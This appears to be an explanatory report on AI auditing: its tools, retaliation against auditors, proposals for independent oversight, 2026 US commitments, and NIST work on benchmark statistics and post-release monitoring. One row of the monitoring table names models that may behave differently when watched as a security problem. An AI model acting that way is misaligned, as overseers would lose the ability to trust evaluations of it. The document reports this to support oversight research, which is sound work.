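Auditors have plenty of tools for performance analysis, but several interviewees doubted the methods behind them. The most popular of these tools on GitHub, SHAP, explains a prediction by dividing the credit for it among the model's inputs. Suppose a lender's model estimates that an average applicant has a 50% chance of repaying a loan and that one particular applicant has a 70% chance. Given only this applicant's income, the model would estimate 60%, and given only the postcode, it would estimate 55%.

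Income therefore adds 10 points when it comes first and 15 when it comes after the postcode, an average of 12.5. The postcode adds 5 points when it comes first and 10 when it comes second, an average of 7.5. The two shares add up to the 20 points by which this applicant differs from the average.

SHAP's feature scores add up correctly, but an auditor can't use them to determine whether a lender should use postcodes or what the applicant could do to get the loan. Ojewale and colleagues cite earlier research that criticises SHAP for such reasons, and note that official guidance often suggests it anyway. A government auditor said that tests that vary a model's inputs have a related problem, because they may use combinations of features that no real user has.

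Other auditors often cannot check a tool's method. About 30% of the performance tools are proprietary, compared with 22% of the whole catalogue. Most performance tools deal with accuracy, explainability or fairness, but interviewees also wanted to examine privacy and transparency. Only two of the tools support qualitative analysis.

Existing standards also left unsettled what audits should measure. One auditor who worked in civil society asked, "What are we auditing for?" Some auditors found the frameworks too vague, and others found them too focused on fairness.

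A company can even benefit from an audit that carefully measures the wrong thing. For example, a developer could test how accurately a program predicts "trustworthiness" and publish a good score without addressing whether anyone should use such a program. Ojewale and colleagues call this audit washing, the use of an audit to make an unethical practice look legitimate.

### Retaliation

External auditors also worry about retaliation from companies. Scraping and data donation may break a platform's terms of service, and interviewees feared that this could expose them to prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US anti-hacking law with no clear exemption for public-interest research. The journalist called the amount of legal work needed to launch a single tool "insane".

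In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of the researchers behind Ad Observer, a data donation tool they were using to audit Facebook's advertising. The company first suggested that an FTC privacy order had left it no choice, but retreated from that claim after the FTC called it inaccurate. In its public explanation, Facebook argued that research could not justify compromising people's privacy, and it repeatedly described the project's activity as "unauthorized", a key term in the anti-hacking law.

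Donated data does raise privacy concerns, since a volunteer's screen can show information about other people. But after the FTC's response, Facebook could no longer claim that the regulator required the suspension. The case also shows the limits of collecting data independently. The researchers had bypassed Facebook's official channels but could not stop the company from shutting them out of its platform.

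Other interviewees described less public forms of pressure. One said an audited organisation had blocked the publication of results, and another mentioned undue restrictions on an audit's scope. Internal auditors can also lose their jobs or miss promotions. The study has no figures on how often any of this happens. A civil society auditor said companies had seldom taken legal action so far, but expected more attacks once the work became "threatening enough". The same auditor said some organisations already hired outside auditors partly to avoid the legal risk themselves.

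## The case for independent audits, and how oversight stands in 2026

In their two audit papers, Steed and co-authors want lawmakers, funders and researchers to supply much of what auditors lack. Their proposals rest mainly on interviews and case comparisons, which are better evidence of what auditors need than of what would work. Other industries offer more evidence of what would work. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compares audits in fields from company accounts to nursing homes and children's toys, and reviews research on what makes them reliable. Raji also co-wrote both of Steed's audit papers, so overlap in the recommendations is unsurprising, but other people did the research behind this comparison.

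### Finding systems and harms

Outsiders cannot audit a system they have never heard of. Several of the people Ojewale and colleagues interviewed therefore proposed legally requiring companies to disclose their AI systems, along with the model version, intended uses, expected users and past audit results. Without the version, a company can dismiss a finding by saying that the auditor tested an old model.

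Ojewale and colleagues also suggest requiring companies and government agencies to report incidents in a standard format, because a list of systems does not show which ones do harm. Raji and colleagues recommend a national system that accepts complaints from third parties, much as the US Food and Drug Administration collects reports of harm from medicines. Complaints can help inspectors choose what to inspect. In one study, complaints about nursing homes predicted how the homes would do at later inspections.

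But not everyone is equally likely to complain. People in low-income and minority neighbourhoods, for example, report fewer street problems to city hotlines. An AI complaints system with the same bias could steer auditors away from the people with the most problems to report, so Raji and colleagues want its operators to seek out minority views and adjust for differences in how often groups report problems.

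Disclosure can also backfire. Privacy pop-ups on European websites have worn users out without protecting them much better, and a notice about every algorithm might do the same. This is a good objection to notifying individual users, but it applies less to a public register that auditors consult.

### Access the company does not control

One journalist's ideal was an "inspectability API", a standard interface that every platform would have to provide. Researchers could use it to change a user's profile or location and compare what the platform shows. An auditor at a startup preferred an independent public archive of the relevant data. The archive would leave the company with less control, because a platform that runs its own interface could still return cleaner results than real users get.

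Studies of other inspections suggest this is a real risk. Patients at 205 English hospitals found the wards cleaner during inspection periods. In another study, audits by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers missed several major violations, partly because managers had screened the information and interviews beforehand.

Companies object that open access would endanger privacy and security, and their concern is reasonable. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026), a NIST report that Steed co-wrote, cites research showing that timestamps and activity details could identify a user even without a name. It also notes that a company may be legally unable to share personal data without consent. However, every established audit system that Raji and colleagues surveyed gives auditors some way to see confidential information. Confidentiality is a reason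 to vet auditors and restrict what they may copy or publish, but not to let the audited company decide what they see.

The journalist would rather have an exemption from the US anti-hacking law than the platform-run access that the EU's Digital Services Act promises researchers. In the journalist's experience, platforms required to provide access always found a way to make it useless for accountability.

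An exemption would let researchers collect what users can see, such as the adverts a site shows to different profiles, without fear of prosecution. It would not give them training data or internal test results, or stop a platform from closing their accounts, as Facebook did in the Ad Observer case. Ojewale and colleagues do not choose between an exemption and platform-run tools, but they want policymakers to ensure that such tools are never the only means of access.

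### Protecting and paying auditors

Ojewale and colleagues recommend changes to the law to help auditors who face retaliation, and legal funds or services for those who cannot afford a lawyer. Birhane and colleagues also support legal protection for external auditors.

Auditors under contract face a different pressure, because a disappointed client can hire someone else next time. The evidence from other industries is strongest on this point. In a two-year randomised trial, environmental audits were more accurate when a common fund paid the auditors than when the audited firms did. Car owners who can choose where to have their emissions tested tend to avoid strict stations. An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that auditors were more lenient towards businesses they had inspected before. Forcing companies to change auditors regularly might reduce this leniency, but each new auditor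 has to learn the company's systems, and studies of compulsory rotation have had mixed results.

Raji and colleagues therefore favour letting a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or paying auditors from a central fund. They also propose an oversight board like the one the US created for financial auditors in 2002, after Enron collapsed. Enron's auditor had also been earning consulting fees from the company. A board for AI auditors could discipline them and forbid them to sell other services to the companies they audit.

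A fund for mandatory audits would not necessarily help journalists and academics, who choose their own targets and have no client. Ojewale and colleagues ask foundations and lawmakers drafting audit laws to set aside long-term money for tools, because scrapers soon stop working without repairs. They suggest that an organisation such as the Linux Foundation could help maintain tools, and that a central repository could keep auditors from rebuilding tools that already exist. One interviewee wanted tools to carry expiry dates so that nobody would rely on outdated ones.

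They also want tool builders to publish their methods, and suggest that the law could require auditors to explain theirs alongside their results, so that other people can check the work. HireVue, by contrast, made readers sign a non-disclosure agreement before they could see the audit of its hiring software. If auditors publish their exact test questions, though, a developer can train a model to pass them. Auditors could avoid this by publishing the method and keeping some questions secret.

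### Audit washing and the limits of audits

In one example of audit washing, the facial recognition company Clearview AI claimed to be "100% accurate" across demographic groups under a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union. Raji and colleagues point out that even a correct figure would not resolve the legal and ethical objections to how Clearview had obtained its photographs of faces.

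Raji and colleagues recommend a precise scope. For example, an auditor might ask whether an advertising platform violates a particular part of US housing law, rather than "Is there bias?" Birhane and colleagues agree that specific audits have more effect, but warn that a narrow one can hide a wider problem. Precision also offers little protection if the company chooses the question, as Clearview's very specific claim shows.

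An audit also needs consequences. Ojewale and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which over 65% of audit practitioners said they lacked a commitment from audited organisations to fix problems within a set time. One of their interviewees said designing the penalties should be as important as designing the audit.

Audits cannaddress some harms. Birhane and colleagues mention the chilling effect of surveillance and the concentration of corporate power. A surveillance system could pass every test of accuracy and fairness and still frighten people out of attending a protest, so objections to it would have to be based on rights. Raji and colleagues conclude that audits alone are unlikely to bring accountability, and they therefore argue for designing the surrounding institutions carefully. The two later papers largely agree.

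### The commitments of December 2026

In December 2026 the White House said that six AI companies would hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists them as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, and also reports January dates for control standards and board reviews. The deadlines fall under a September accord, which Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes as "nonbinding", quoting the news site Semafor. Faisal (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that companies face no penalty for missing the deadlines.

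These "external" auditors will be under contract, which makes them internal by Birhane and colleagues' definition. The auditors that Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires are also internal in this sense. The Act treats external auditors separately, as "vetted researchers" who can get access to platform data under Article 40.

Raji and colleagues warn that a hired audit may be no better than a company's own review if the company picks and pays the auditor, controls the scope and access, and has to do little about the results. Under the accord, companies hire their own auditors, so much depends on the contract terms for scope, access and publication. Companies also have to hire the auditors in December, before the control standards are due, so they may sign contracts without knowing what the auditors should check against.

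The deadlines also do little for outsiders. A journalist who tests one of these companies' models uninvited gains no data or legal protection when the company hires its own auditor. By contrast, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models itself since August 2026, so the company does not choose its examiner.

### Measurement research at CAISI

CAISI, Steed's current employer, has a narrower role than the audit papers describe for a regulator. According to NIST, it makes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluates models for national security risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. Steed's writing there is published as agency work, so it is not evidence of Steed's personal views on audit policy.

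One of the open questions that Keller, Steed and Bergman list in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science* concerns construct validity, or whether a test measures what its designers say it does. A set of maths problems measures how many of those problems a model gets right, so a developer who reports the score as "mathematical reasoning" is claiming more than the test measured. Steed and Caliskan's skin-tone test has the same problem if a model is responding to the brightness of the pictures rather than skin tone.

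The post also notes that evaluators seldom involve the public, and asks how they should. The audit papers similarly call for working with the people a system affects. But the post treats public involvement as a research question, and does not discuss who should have the right to test a system or what should happen after a bad result.

### How much a benchmark score can tell

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3), by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, including Steed (2026), deals with uncertainty in benchmark scores. It separates two quantities that evaluators often confuse.

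Suppose a model answers 80 of a benchmark's 100 questions correctly and gives the same answers every time the test is repeated. Its benchmark accuracy, which covers only these questions, is 80% with practically no uncertainty. Its generalized accuracy, which covers similar questions in general, is less certain because a different 100 might be harder. The standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 0.04, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 72% to 88%.

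Now suppose a second model scores 84% and also gives the same answers every time. It solves ten questions the first model misses, and misses six the first one solves. It is certainly better on this benchmark. But as an estimate for similar questions, the 4-point difference has a margin of error of about 8 points, so the second model may be no better on those.

Keller and colleagues recommend considering a generalized linear mixed model, a statistical method that other fields already use widely. It estimates the ability of each AI model and the difficulty of each question together. A simple version looks like this:

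log(chance of a right answer / chance of a wrong answer) = ability of the AI model − difficulty of the question

A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0, and a 27% chance with one of difficulty 2. The method treats the difficulties as a sample from a wider range, which allows conclusions about questions outside the benchmark. It often gives narrower confidence intervals than simple averages, but it relies on more assumptions, and the narrower interval is misleading if those assumptions are wrong.

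The researchers used results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. NIST's announcement, *New Report*, describes two tasks, reading simple tables and judging whether arguments were logically valid, on which a set of models averaged about 83%. The models answered more consistently when table questions were repeated than when logic questions were. Repeating questions would therefore expose more unreliable answers in the logic task, even though the averages were the same.

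These methods answer some of the auditors' doubts about performance analysis, since they require evaluators to say what a score refers to and how certain it is. But they can't reveal a problem that evaluators don't test for. Raji and colleagues recount that NIST's regular tests of facial recognition did not measure differences between demographic groups until after the *Gender Shades* audit. For years, NIST therefore missed that Asian and African American people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified, which a better confidence interval around the overall accuracy would not have revealed.

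### Monitoring systems after release

Tests before release also miss problems that appear only in use. Rao and colleagues held three workshops in 2025 and reviewed 87 papers for NIST AI 800-4, the monitoring report. The report's attendance figures for each workshop add up to 216, although it elsewhere gives a total of over 250. Two reviewers sorted the workshop comments by theme. The resulting six categories of monitoring each have their own problems.

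| Category | What it checks | One problem the report identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Too few reliable answers to compare outputs with |
| Operations | Whether the service stays consistent | Logs scattered across many machines |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | Little knowledge of how users change their behaviour |
| Security | Whether attackers can exploit or misuse it | Models that may behave differently when watched |
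| Compliance | Whether it follows laws and other rules | Little tracking of terms-of-service violations |
| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people | Harms spread too thinly to appear in individual reports |

Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature. The researchers think this could mean the subject is underexplored. The difference could also reflect how they found the papers, since they started with ones CAISI's experts already knew, then followed the references.

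Many of the obstacles match those in Ojewale and colleagues' interviews, including missing standards, proprietary information and weak incentives to report incidents. Steed worked on both studies. The workshops drew on a broader group that included model developers and federal agencies. One participant asked, "How do we trust internal compliance monitoring when there are many compliance failures?" Another said third-party evaluations are often one-off and wanted lasting infrastructure for repeating them.

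Participants also asked how monitoring differs from an audit, and the report does not answer this. Under Birhane and colleagues' definition, the difference is in independence and purpose, so a company that tracks its chatbot's errors only to improve the product is not auditing it.

The report documents problems for researchers to work on, but does not propose a right of access or legal protection for outside auditors. NIST has since gone a little further on incidents by announcing key practices for readiness and response. These concern training and evaluation, so they would not give the public a place to report harm from a system already in use.
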